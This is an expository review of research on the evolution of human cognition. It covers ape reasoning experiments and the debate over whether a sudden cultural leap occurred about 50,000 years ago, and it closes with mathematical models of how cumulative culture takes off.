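Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 narrowed the gap by finding more capable reasoning in chimpanzees. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported in 2025 that chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda change their minds for good reasons. A chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one of two boxes, made a choice, and then got a clue in favour of the other box. Some clues were strong, such as seeing the food, and others weak, such as hearing something rattle. Chimpanzees mostly switched when the new clue was stronger and kept to their first choice when it was weaker. They also took account of evidence about the clues themselves. For instance, they relied less on the rattle if they learned that a stone could have made it. Simply following the latest clue would not produce this pattern.

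In 2025, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye found that three bonobos pointed to hidden food more quickly and more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. In 2026, Amalia Bastos and Krupenye reported that Kanzi, a bonobo trained in language, kept track of imaginary juice. An experimenter pretended to fill two empty cups and then pretended to empty one. Kanzi chose the correct cup about two-thirds of the time when asked where the juice was. When one cup held real juice, he usually chose it over the pretend juice, so he was probably not mistaking the pretence for reality.

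These results suggest that apes can reason to some degree about evidence, other minds and imaginary situations, but they do not show that these abilities are as strong or flexible as in people. Kanzi had an exceptional upbringing, so his results may reflect what an ape can learn more than what apes normally do.

### A difference in kind or in capacity?

Darwin thought that human minds differ from those of other animals in degree and not in kind. The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in "Darwin's mistake" (2008). They argued that many animals learn how things look and what tends to follow what, but only humans reason about relations that don't depend on appearance. For example, a chimpanzee can learn which stones crack nuts, but a person can also think of weight as a hidden cause that explains why a branch bends.

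Penn's team reinterpreted experiments in which animals seemed to understand the relation "same". Baboons and pigeons could match one display of sixteen identical pictures to another, but usually did much worse when each display had only two pictures. They may have been comparing how varied the displays looked, which is harder to judge with two pictures than with sixteen. If animals cannot represent relations at all, extra memory would not help them.

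Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the human advantage instead to information capacity, the amount of information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They think growth in this capacity alone could have produced language, mathematics and complex tools, because a learner can discover a rule only by holding enough of the pattern in mind at once. For example, a learner must hold at least four letters of the sequence ABABAB in mind to see that AB repeats.

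They tested the idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that can generate a given sequence. If the program is shorter than the sequence, the model has found a rule. Very short sequences generally have no such program, so even a perfect learner can only memorise them. The model could find rules once it could hold more than four or five items. A learner with room for six items could therefore find rules that a learner with room for three would never find, however long it practised, and this small difference in memory would look like a difference in kind.

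Several findings fit this account. People spontaneously group symbols in nested patterns, and macaques can learn to do so with more training. Children with better working memory are more likely to group symbols this way. Adults who have to remember something else while matching objects tend to match them by appearance instead of by their relations, much as apes do.

But the numeral test results are hard to reconcile with the theory. Chimpanzees that can hold five items about as well as people should be close to or beyond the model's limit, but apes typically fail at analogies between two pairs of things, which involve only four. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that performance after a year of practice with the same nine numerals does not measure general capacity. They would then need an independent measure, and they acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly. Without one, they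 could explain any failure by claiming that the task demanded too much capacity.

Better experiments could separate the two views. Researchers could measure working memory on neutral tasks, then compare apes with children who remember the same number of items. If the children still did much better with relations, and neither group had learned words or symbols for them, memory could not be the whole explanation. Researchers could also reduce the memory load by leaving all the objects in sight. On the capacity view, apes should then improve on relations that are new to them, but on Penn's view they should still fail even with very few objects.

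A third test is whether animals apply what they have learned to problems that look different. Chimpanzees and rooks that learn to get food out of a tube with a trap in it can handle a similar tube, but not one that looks quite different, as Penn's theory predicts. However, children under about five often fail in the same way and later succeed, though their genes haven't changed. Their growing capacity or vocabulary could explain the improvement.

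The evidence fits a large difference in general capacity better than a single missing ability, because apes often succeed on the simplest version of a task and fail on longer versions. It does not rule out a few specifically human adaptations, most plausibly for language. The bonobo's failure to string symbols together could result from too little memory, the lack of such an adaptation, or both.

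### Brain size and test scores among living people

The link between brain size and intelligence in living humans, which some people take as a guide to evolution, is weak. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Other large analyses found correlations between about 0.2 and 0.3, so volume accounts for only about 4 to 9 percent of the variation in scores.

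Extending this relationship to chimpanzees gives an absurd answer. With a standard deviation of 10 percent, the chimpanzee average of 405 cc is about 12 standard deviations below the human average of 1,330 cc on a logarithmic scale. At a correlation of 0.24, the predicted difference in test scores is

12 × 0.24 ≈ 2.9 standard deviations,

or about 43 IQ points. A chimpanzee would have an IQ of 57. Most people with that score can hold a conversation, and many learn to read simple texts.

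The calculation fails because human brains share the same design whatever their size. People with larger and smaller brains have the same long childhood and the same capacity for language, and their brains differ in size partly for reasons unrelated to thinking, such as height. The difference between species includes all the changes in development and wiring that accumulated over millions of years. Inferring differences between individuals from differences between species is no safer. Herculano-Houzel warns that although primate species with larger brains have more neurons, this need not be true of individuals within a species. In preliminary data on rats of the same age, the animals with larger brains did not have more neurons.

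### Estimating the abilities of extinct species

Researchers have also used comparisons of living primates to estimate how intelligent extinct ones were. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) starts from a score for general ability, called *G*. The score comes from research by Simon Reader and colleagues, who searched more than 4,000 articles and counted reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others, and a single factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation.

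Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues measured how *G* relates to brain volume in 68 living species, then used skull volumes and the family tree to estimate *G* for 68 extinct ones. They conclude that the largest rise came after the human and gorilla lines split about 10 million years ago.

*G* seems to measure something real, since it correlates at 0.48 with performance in laboratory tests, but that leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained. The estimates for extinct species are a larger problem, because they come from brain volume and ancestry and so contain no independent evidence about behaviour. If some hominin had crossed a threshold and become far more intelligent without much brain growth, its estimated *G* would not show it.

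An older formula makes the problem easy to see. In 1999, Michael Beran and colleagues tested 116 primates from 12 genera on how well they adapted when the rewarded choice in a task changed. From the results they derived

flexibility score = 0.05 × brain volume in cc − 7.2.

Chimpanzees score 13 points, *Homo erectus* from Java and China 41, living humans 59 and Neanderthals 64. The small-brained *Homo floresiensis* scores 14, almost the same as a chimpanzee, despite its sophisticated tools. The formula is linear in brain volume, so the flexibility it predicts speeds up or slows down exactly when brain volume does. All the scores above the gorilla's also lie beyond the range of the animals that Beran's team tested.

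## Was there a sudden cultural leap about 50,000 years ago?

Tools, ornaments and campsites are better evidence of what extinct people could do than brain volume is. For much of the twentieth century, these remains seemed to show that human behaviour changed abruptly between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, long after brains had reached their present size. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition*, popular books by Jared Diamond and Yuval Noah Harari have spread this story of a "cognitive revolution". If a mutation suddenly rewired the brain, such a leap could have been a break in the trend. It could also have been a threshold effect, with culture starting to develop rapidly even though brains were no longer changing much.

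### What changed in Europe

Mellars (2002), in *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans*, lists a dozen changes in the European record, all radiocarbon-dated to between about 43,000 and 35,000 years ago. Radiocarbon dating makes objects of that age look a few thousand years too young. Toolmakers switched from flakes to long, regular blades, and began to carve bone, antler and ivory into standard shapes. People made beads and pendants in large numbers, some from shells carried several hundred kilometres. They cut regular rows of notches into bones, possibly to keep count, and made flutes from bird bones. They carved figures of animals and people, and drew animals on the walls of Chauvet Cave in France. In some regions the number of occupied sites rose sharply, which suggests that there were more people.

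Mellars thinks the change may have mattered as much as the later invention of farming. Many researchers took the sudden abundance of art and ornaments as a sign that language had become more complex, perhaps because the brain had changed.

But most of these novelties appeared in each region at about the time *Homo sapiens* arrived there and the Neanderthals disappeared. An archaeologist digging in Sydney would find that iron, glass and sheep bones all first appear in 1788, when British colonists brought them. Similarly, the European layers show when a culture arrived but not how long it took to develop. The evidence for that has to come from Africa, where the newcomers' ancestors had lived.

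### Klein's late mutation

Supporters of a revolution mostly accept that modern behaviour began in Africa. Longa Martínez (2010), in *A critical note on Mcbrearty and Brooks (2000) 'The revolution that wasn't'*, says that none of them denies it. Richard Klein, who proposed the late mutation, thinks it arose in Africa about 50,000 years ago and that its carriers then spread across the world.

Klein's main argument, in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (1995), is about timing. Bodies and behaviour both changed slowly and more or less together until about 50,000 years ago, when behaviour began to change faster and faster while bodies hardly changed. Brains had been about their present size for 100,000 years by then, so Klein infers that a mutation altered their organisation and made people far more inventive, possibly by allowing modern language.

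Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002) describes Klein's evidence from caves on the South African coast. The people who camped there between about 120,000 and 60,000 years ago had modern-looking skeletons, made good stone tools and used fire. But they hunted eland, a docile antelope, and mostly left the more dangerous buffalo alone. They did not fish and rarely made tools from bone. People who lived in the same caves about 20,000 years ago hunted buffalo, fished and made bone tools. Klein also contrasts the *Homo sapiens* who reached the Middle East about 100,000 years ago, and later gave way to Neanderthals, with those who entered Europe after 50,000 years ago and replaced the Neanderthals within a few thousand years.

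The comparison of the caves is weaker evidence than it seems. Drought had made the region uninhabitable between the two periods being compared, so we cannot tell from the finds whether the change took one thousand years or forty thousand. People might also have started hunting buffalo because they had better weapons or because there were more of them to feed.

Klein concedes that nobody can test the mutation directly, because skulls do not preserve the brain's wiring. In 2002, Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* presented the new findings on *FOXP2* as support for his hypothesis, but Neanderthals turned out to have the same protein changes. But he named evidence that would refute the hypothesis, such as numerous modern-looking artefacts from Africa that were indisputably much older than 45,000 years. A few would not be enough, since they might have slipped down from younger layers or been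 made by what he called "an occasional premodern Leonardo".

### The African record

In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks published a long reply titled "The revolution that wasn't". In their abstract, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006) reprints, they blamed the idea of a revolution on a Eurocentric bias. They argued that most of the revolution's supposed components appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. They concluded that people had developed them gradually and later taken them to other continents. The table lists some of the evidence, including later finds.

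| Approximate date (years ago) | Place | Find |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Olorgesailie, Kenya | Ground red ochre; obsidian from 25 to 50 km away or further |
| Before 285,000 | Kapthurin, Kenya | Blades, grindstones and pigment |
| 160,000 | Pinnacle Point, South Africa | Stone heated to make it easier to flake |
| 110,000–90,000 | Skhul and Qafzeh, Israel | Burials with a boar's jaw and deer antlers; pierced shells |
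| 90,000 | Katanda, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Barbed bone points (disputed date) |
| 80,000–75,000 | Blombos Cave, South Africa | Ochre engraved with criss-cross patterns; shell beads |

The Conversation's *The revolution that wasn't* describes the Olorgesailie finds, and McBrearty and Tryon (2006) describe those from Kapthurin. *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) gives the date for heated stone, and *Climate Change, Genetics or Human Choice* (Teske, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2007) gives the date for the beads. The rest comes from Mellars.

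Some of these finds are better evidence of symbolic thought than others. People can use ochre, an iron-rich mineral, to treat hides as well as to paint, so lumps of it prove little. Engraved patterns are stronger evidence because they have no obvious practical use. Klein might have dismissed the first two engraved pieces from Blombos as isolated masterpieces, but *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* reports multiple engraved plaques from the cave, and pierced shells from several sites. This comes close to the repeated, well-documented finds he asked for. The Katanda points remain doubtful. Klein notes that they are less worn than animal bones from the same layers, and that large collections from African sites of similar age contain nothing like them.

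Later work has also cast doubt on the gradual build-up that McBrearty and Brooks proposed. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the record region by region and found neither a point at which a complete package appeared nor a steady accumulation across the continent. Innovations began at different times in different places, lasted for a while and often disappeared. At Varsche River in South Africa, for example, people used ostrich-egg flasks and an unusual way of heating stone from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, then both disappeared. Between about 75,000 and 70,000 years ago, people across southern Africa made sea-shell beads and finely flaked spearheads. Their successors made beads from ostrich eggshell instead and tipped their weapons with small, standardised arrowheads.

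These disappearances are hard to explain with a mutation. If an improved brain had produced the beads and engravings of 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, people should have kept making them, but *The acheulean handaxe* points out that many such objects are missing from the record between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago. Klein could answer that innovations did not last until the decisive mutation happened, about 50,000 years ago.

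Finds from Australia and Indonesia are hard to reconcile with that answer. To reach Australia, people had to cross 80 to 100 kilometres of open sea, and Klein himself cites dates of 53,000 to 60,000 years for early Australian sites. In 2024, Adhi Agus Oktaviana and colleagues reported a painting of a pig and human-like figures on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi that was at least 51,200 years old. In January 2026 they reported a hand stencil on Muna, a small island nearby, that was at least 67,800 years old. They measured the decay of uranium in mineral crusts that had grown over the paint, which gives a minimum age. If *Homo sapiens* made the stencil, people in Indonesia were decorating caves almost 20,000 years before the mutation is supposed to have arisen in Africa. There are no human bones to identify the artist's species, and a hand stencil requires less skill than a picture. But a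 late African mutation would have had to reach these populations as well as the southern Africans who had separated from everyone else about 300,000 years ago.

### How a record can look more sudden than it was

Old objects are rarer partly because more of them have rotted or eroded away. Suppose natural processes destroy 2 percent of the surviving beads every thousand years. About 40 percent will last for 45,000 years, but only 16 percent will last for 90,000. Even if people had always made the same number of beads, archaeologists would find two and a half times as many from 45,000 years ago as from 90,000 years ago.

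This sort of loss, though, would make the number of surviving objects rise only gradually toward the present. At the same rate, 36 percent of beads would survive from 50,000 years ago and 45 percent from 40,000 years ago, which is only about a quarter more. Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2024), in *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago*, corrected the Old World record for losses over time and still found a rapid rise in symbolic objects. People did start making more of these objects, at least where archaeologists have looked.

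Archaeologists have worked intensively in Europe for more than a century, while Africa has had far less money and attention. Africa also has few deep caves like Lascaux, where stable conditions protect paintings. Rare objects are especially easy to miss where few sites have been dug. If one site in fifty from a certain period contains beads, a team that digs ten sites has an 82 percent chance of finding none, while a team that digs two hundred can expect to find about four with beads. The second team will naturally conclude that beads were an established custom.

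Some people with fully modern minds also leave little durable evidence of symbolic thought. The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes examined the belongings of present-day African foragers and found that little of their symbolic culture would survive for archaeologists, because they move often and mostly use perishable materials. These foragers clearly have language and symbolic thought, so a site without ornaments is weak evidence that its inhabitants lacked these abilities. It isn't evidence that they had them either, and the question remains open for most people who lived before 100,000 years ago.

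### Counting innovations

The dates when innovations first appeared give a rough test of whether there was one leap. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) lists 103 innovations from the last 3.3 million years, from stone hammers to number symbols, and gives the earliest well-established date for each. The table groups them by period. An innovation dated exactly to a boundary counts in the later period, except that those from 40,000 years ago count in the earlier one.

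| Years ago | New innovations | Per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million–600,000 | 18 | 0.07 |
| 600,000–300,000 | 18 | 0.6 |
| 300,000–100,000 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 100,000–80,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 80,000–60,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 60,000–50,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 50,000–40,000 | 19 | 19 |
| Since 40,000 | 8 | 2 |

The burst of innovation that Klein and Mellars describe appears in the record, but another of about the same size came before it. The earlier burst has twenty innovations in 20,000 years, including bone awls, bows and arrows, pierced beads, fish traps and poison. The later one was faster, with nineteen in 10,000 years, and it includes the first eyed needles and almost all the figurative art. The overall rate of innovation had already risen about tenfold by 300,000 years ago. *What Stimulated Rapid, Cumulative Innovation After 100,000 Years Ago* (Wadley, 2021) also describes innovations building up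 after 100,000 years ago without a revolution.

The exact numbers aren't very reliable. Seven of the nineteen innovations in the later burst are varieties of art that the list counts separately, such as engraving pictures with one technique and with several. The list splits beads and bone tools in a similar way, which raises the count for the earlier burst. Many dates are round numbers, so the lull between the bursts may not be real. New finds also keep changing the dates. For instance, the list puts the first single-colour painting of a recognisable subject at 45,000 years ago, but the pig on Sulawesi is older. Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge that a list drawn up twenty years earlier would have looked very different.

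They compiled it for another purpose, to estimate what kind of teaching each innovation required. They scored every innovation themselves, then revised the scores after consulting specialists. They conclude that people could explain things to one another, perhaps with a mixture of gestures and speech, at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. Both estimates fall well before Klein's mutation, but they rest on judgements about how people today would teach the same skills.

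### Steps in making a stone tool

Stone tools survive from every period, so they allow a more even comparison. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured complexity by counting the distinct steps in making a tool. They analysed 62 ways of making tools from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*.

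To estimate what toolmakers can manage without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault looked at tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, stones flaked by people with no training, and random flaking. These involved one to six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Hominin tools stayed within that range until about 1.8 million years ago, then took four to seven steps until about 600,000 years ago. After that, some took as many as eighteen. Paige and Perreault infer that toolmakers had begun to rely on knowledge built up over generations.

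This rise happened more than half a million years before the Upper Palaeolithic, when brains were growing fast. It also happened around the time the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals separated, so both lineages may have inherited cumulative culture. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* also places the rise before the end of the Lower Palaeolithic, based on handaxes from which toolmakers had struck carefully planned flakes.

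But the number of steps is an imperfect measure. Sixty-two methods is a small sample for 3.3 million years, and the longest sequence in a period depends partly on how many sites archaeologists have studied. More steps also do not always make a tool harder to produce. In the prepared-core technique, a toolmaker first shapes a block of stone so that a single blow will remove a flake of the desired form. Sterelny and Hiscock point out that mistakes are easier to correct with this technique than when making a handaxe, where every strike matters. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues more generally that no existing dataset is good enough to test whether technology becomes more complex over time.

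Stone tools also don't show most of what people knew. Hominins were living far outside Africa by about 2 million years ago, where they had to deal with unfamiliar plants, animals and seasons. Before 1 million years ago, they were hunting large animals or driving predators from their kills. The knowledge this required would not have added steps to making a stone tool, but Sterelny and Hiscock take these activities as evidence that some knowledge was already accumulating.

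Two discoveries in 2025 show how much of the early record may still be missing. In March, Ignacio de la Torre and colleagues described 27 tools that hominins at Olduvai Gorge made 1.5 million years ago, mostly from the limb bones of elephants and hippopotamuses. The oldest previous evidence of regular bone toolmaking was about a million years younger. The tools show that working bone did not require a modern mind, though their makers flaked the bone much as they flaked stone, rather than carving it like the points and needles on Klein's list.

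In December, Rob Davis, Nick Ashton and colleagues reported evidence that people made fire at Barnham in eastern England about 400,000 years ago. They found repeatedly heated clay, flint handaxes shattered by heat and two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint. Pyrite is rare in the area, so people probably brought it there. Before this, the oldest direct evidence of fire-making was only about 50,000 years old, although Colagè and d'Errico had already dated the skill to about 400,000 years ago in their list.

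### Neanderthal ornaments and cave art

American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* cites João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico, who argue that Neanderthal pigments, beads and burials show symbol use. If so, symbols did not depend on a late mutation in *Homo sapiens*. *Earliest Known Use of Marine Resources by Neanderthals* reports that Neanderthals also gathered shellfish, which some researchers had treated as a mark of the modern mind. The evidence, from the Spanish coast, is about 150,000 years old, only slightly younger than the oldest evidence from South Africa, at 164,000 years.

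The best-known ornaments come from the Grotte du Renne, a cave in central France. Its layers from about 42,000 to 36,000 years ago contain shaped bone pins, pierced animal teeth, traces of what may have been huts, and human teeth that look Neanderthal. At another French site, a Neanderthal skeleton lay among stone tools like those at the Grotte du Renne. *Homo sapiens* was entering western Europe at the time, so the Neanderthals may have copied the ornaments. Klein saw that copying would not solve the problem, because if Neanderthals could learn to live in an Upper Palaeolithic way, they were not biologically incapable of it. He had no convincing explanation for why so few of them did.

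Cave art would be stronger evidence if its date were secure, because it would be too old to have been copied from *Homo sapiens*. In 2018, Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated red markings in three Spanish caves to at least 64,000 years ago, about 20,000 years before *Homo sapiens* settled in the region. They used uranium in the crusts over the paint, as the researchers on Sulawesi did. Critics replied that water can wash uranium out of a crust and make it seem older than it is, and that some of the samples might not have covered the paint. The dispute continues, and the same chemical problem could in principle affect the Indonesian dates.

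Even if the Spanish dates are wrong, Neanderthals at the Grotte du Renne probably made or at least wore ornaments. They left far fewer ornaments than the *Homo sapiens* who followed, but this need not mean that their brains were less capable. Sterelny and Hiscock point to evidence that Neanderthals lived in smaller and more isolated groups, needed more food per person and had children who often went hungry. Such groups would have had less spare time to experiment and would have been more likely to lose a skill when the few people who had mastered it died.

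### Brain size and brain shape

Brain volume cannot explain a change 50,000 years ago, because it had reached its modern range by about 300,000 years ago. But the braincase kept changing shape. In 2018, Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared digital casts of the inside of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls with those of living people. The oldest skulls, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, held modern-sized brains in a long, low braincase. Later ones were rounder, bulging more over the parietal lobes at the upper back and around the cerebellum lower down. Their shape reached the range of living people sometime between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, the dates that *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* also gives.

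This is the only known physical change in the head that might fit a late improvement in the mind, and Klein did not know of it when he wrote. But it seems to have been gradual, and the possible dates for its completion span 65,000 years, so it cannot be matched to a leap at a particular time. It may not even reflect a change in the brain. In 2022, Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues examined skulls of children and adults from Ethiopia and Israel, some of them about 160,000 years old. The children's braincases were shaped like those of children today, and the difference appeared only in adults, as their large faces finished growing. Because brains stop growing well before faces do, Zollikofer's team concluded that the brain itself had hardly changed in 200,000 years.

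Whichever team is right, brains of modern size existed for about 250,000 years, or 10,000 generations, before the Upper Palaeolithic. A large brain was therefore not enough to produce that culture, but this doesn't show that the brain still had to evolve. Longrich argues in *When did humans evolve to become fully human* that we learn about brains from skulls and genes and about culture from artefacts, and that modern brains may have come first. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet nobody thinks that people needed a new mutation to read. Foragers in northern Australia used axes with ground edges and handles when those in the south had none, although no barrier separated them and no one suggests that their brains differed.

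People can also be capable of an invention long before it is worth making. Sterelny and Hiscock explain that a weak, inaccurate bow is worse than a good javelin, so hunters who switch to bows must practice and fail for a while before they catch more. A hungry group cannot risk that. The basic techniques of the African Middle Stone Age, such as preparing cores and attaching stone points to handles, all appear occasionally before that period began. Perhaps only a few people could master them at first, or perhaps they took too long to learn until children grew up around adults who could teach them.

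*Culture, genes, and the human revolution* discusses whether genetic changes were a cause or a consequence of cultural innovation. They may have been both. For instance, once people depended on complicated speech and tools, selection would have favoured children who learned them quickly. Sterelny and Hiscock accept that brains probably improved during the Middle Stone Age, and the archaeological record does not rule this out. But an improvement spread over 200,000 years would not by itself explain why so many innovations appeared and lasted between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. Scerri and Will suggest that a scattered population took many millennia to reach the critical mass at which knowledge reliably accumulates.

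## Can smooth growth in brains produce a sudden jump in ability?

If knowledge accumulates reliably only past some threshold, a culture's knowledge could start to grow quickly without any sudden change in people's brains. Several researchers have modeled this idea mathematically. They disagree about whether a culture passes the threshold through more accurate copying, more people sharing what they know, or a new ability such as language.

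### A simple model of knowledge

Suppose that each generation learns a share *f* of what the previous one knew and discovers an amount *c* for itself. The stock of knowledge *K* then follows the rule

next *K* = *f* × *K* + *c*.

It stops growing when people forget as much as they discover, at

*K* = *c* / (1 − *f*).

A population that keeps half of its knowledge each generation ends up with 2*c*, twice what one generation can discover. One that keeps 90 percent ends up with 10*c*, and one that keeps 99 percent ends up with 100*c*. The same small improvement in copying therefore adds much more knowledge when copying is already good. But knowledge still has a limit whenever *f*, the fraction kept, is below 1.

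The ceiling can disappear if knowledge also helps to produce knowledge, as when one tool makes it possible to invent another. If this effect adds *g* × *K* in each generation, knowledge settles at *c*/(1 − *f* − *g*), but only if *f* + *g* is less than 1. The table shows what happens if *g* is 0.02 and the population starts with no knowledge.

| Share kept (*f*) | Stock after 1,000 generations | What happens next |
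|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12.5*c* | No further growth |
| 0.97 | 100*c* | No further growth |
| 0.98 | 1,000*c* | Grows by *c* per generation |
| 0.99 | 2.1 million *c* | Grows by 1 percent per generation |

If brains improve slowly and steadily, so that *f* rises by 0.01 every 100,000 years, going from 0.90 to 0.97 takes 700,000 years and makes the stock eight times larger. In the 100,000 years after *f* passes 0.98, the stock would grow several hundred million times larger if nothing else stopped it. This is a threshold effect, even though neither brains nor copying improved any faster than before.

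Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, found the same condition with more detailed models. Passing on knowledge makes culture grow exponentially only if culture also makes people more creative.

Culture can also take off without anything passing a critical value. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2020), in *Dynamics of a birth–death process based on combinatorial innovation*, modelled a stock of items that people combine into new ones. The number of items follows a "hockey-stick" curve, growing little for a long time and then rising steeply, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of items. Ten items form 45 pairs, but a hundred form 4,950. If the inventors' ability stayed the same, and each pair always had a 1 in 10,000 chance per generation of producing a new item, ten items would become about 19 after 1,000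 generations, 187 after 2,000 and 2,800 after 2,100.

Neither kind of growth could go on forever. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, points out that the more a culture knows, the more effort each new generation needs to learn it, which may limit how much knowledge can accumulate. In the simple model, *f* would fall as *K* grew.

### Accurate copying

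Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group that could invent ten traits, such as techniques or customs, from scratch and starts with two of them. At each step, the group invents another of the ten, combines two traits it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland ran the simulation ten times for each set of probabilities, with 5,000 steps in each run.

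When the chance of a loss was above 0.5, culture did not build up, and at times the group had no traits. At 0.5 some culture built up, and at 0.4 the number, complexity and usefulness of the traits jumped. The loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30 percent for the rate of combination. The rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

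Lewis and Laland used the loss rate to represent copying accuracy, because small gains in accuracy can make a trait last far longer. Suppose ten children each try to learn a technique, and the group loses it only if all ten fail. If each child has a 30 percent chance of success, the group loses the technique about once in 35 generations. With a 50 percent chance, the loss happens once in 1,024 generations, and with a 70 percent chance, about once in 170,000.

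The critical value of 0.5 follows largely from the model's design, because most steps either add a trait or remove one, so a group that loses traits more than half the time must end up with fewer. Lewis and Laland considered whether losses mattered only because fewer losses automatically meant more innovation in their simulation. When they varied the rates independently, losses still mattered most. But they note that nobody has measured how accurately different species pass on what they know, so we can't use the model to determine whether or when hominins crossed the critical value.

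Accurate copying was also not enough for exponential growth. In two runs with the same loss rate of 0.4, a group that relied mainly on inventing traits from scratch levelled off at fewer than a hundred, while a group that relied mainly on combining and modifying traits accumulated them exponentially, reaching the hundreds. The exponential growth also depends on the assumption that a group with more traits changes them more often, the feedback that Enquist and colleagues require.

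Other animals have not evolved accurate copying, which is puzzling if it is so powerful. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that it requires stricter or harder-to-meet conditions than crude copying. Crude copying evolves even where learning on one's own is demanding and rare, and it does best with simple traits and easy problems. This could explain why many animals learn from one another but hardly any build on what they learn.

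### Population size and contact

At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia. Over the next 8,000 years or so, its people lost a series of valuable skills, probably including making bone tools and cold-weather clothing, according to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004). Henrich proposed that the population was too small to maintain difficult skills.

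In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky and do better. The average skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β* × (ln *N* + 0.577),

where *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, *β* is how much the copies vary and *N* is the number of learners. A larger group is more likely to contain someone who improves on the original. Skill increases only if *N* is greater than

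e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

The critical number is about 227 people if *α* is six times *β*, and about 1,674 for a harder skill with *α* eight times *β*. A group of 1,000 would keep getting better at the first skill while gradually losing the second. *Chapter 13 Demography*, a textbook account of the model, also stresses that the same process can preserve simple skills and destroy complex ones.

In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model to many groups with migration between them. They wanted to explain why the Upper Palaeolithic transition began at different times in different regions, according to Cognition and Culture's *Article for December* (2016). In the extended model, more contact between groups had much the same effect as larger groups. The researchers estimated from genetic data that Europe at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic was about as densely populated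 as sub-Saharan Africa had been when modern behaviour first appeared there. If so, the same brains could have produced very different cultures at different times, depending on how many people were in contact.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected population size as an explanation for both the Tasmanian and the Upper Palaeolithic changes. According to Leiden University's summary, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), no archaeological data show that modern behaviour emerged while populations were growing, or that population size directly affects how fast a society innovates. Vaesen and colleagues also found that the Tasmanian record does not match the models' predictions.

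Defenders of the models replied that the critics had ignored research linking population size to innovation and to the complexity of languages. For instance, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had reported in 2010 that Pacific island societies with more people had more kinds of fishing tools. Laboratory experiments also provide some support. In many of them, people pass paper aeroplanes, baskets or puzzle solutions along a chain. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of this work, reports that improvements are more likely to build up in larger or partly connected groups, and when people can teach or talk.

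However, the experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, object that the experiments rarely test whether a group has made something no individual could have invented alone. A group may solve a puzzle faster than one person only because its members learn faster together.

Henrich's formula also suggests why the dispute is hard to settle. Doubling the population adds only 0.69 × *β* to the change in skill, because *N* appears as a logarithm. Better teaching, or a change of climate that makes a skill less useful, could easily hide an effect of that size. The model depends on the number of people whose skills a learner can copy, which genetic estimates of the breeding population don't measure. Population size is a plausible cause of a cultural threshold, but there is no good evidence that it caused the changes 50,000 years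 ago.

### Brains that evolve together with culture

Muthukrishna and colleagues let brains evolve, whereas all these other models keep them the same. Their simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or about five to six million years. Brain size limits how much an individual can know. A larger brain increases the risk of death, while knowledge reduces it. Genes also influence whether individuals work things out for themselves or learn from others, and how well they identify the most knowledgeable members of their group. The researchers counted a culture as cumulative if an individual working alone would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the culture's average level of knowledge.

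Copying accuracy again mattered most. In populations whose members already learned from others, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once accuracy was above 85 percent. If everyone began by learning alone, which is closer to the situation of most animals, accuracy had to be nearly 100 percent. Copying helps little when nobody knows much, so the first copiers do worse than those who learn alone.

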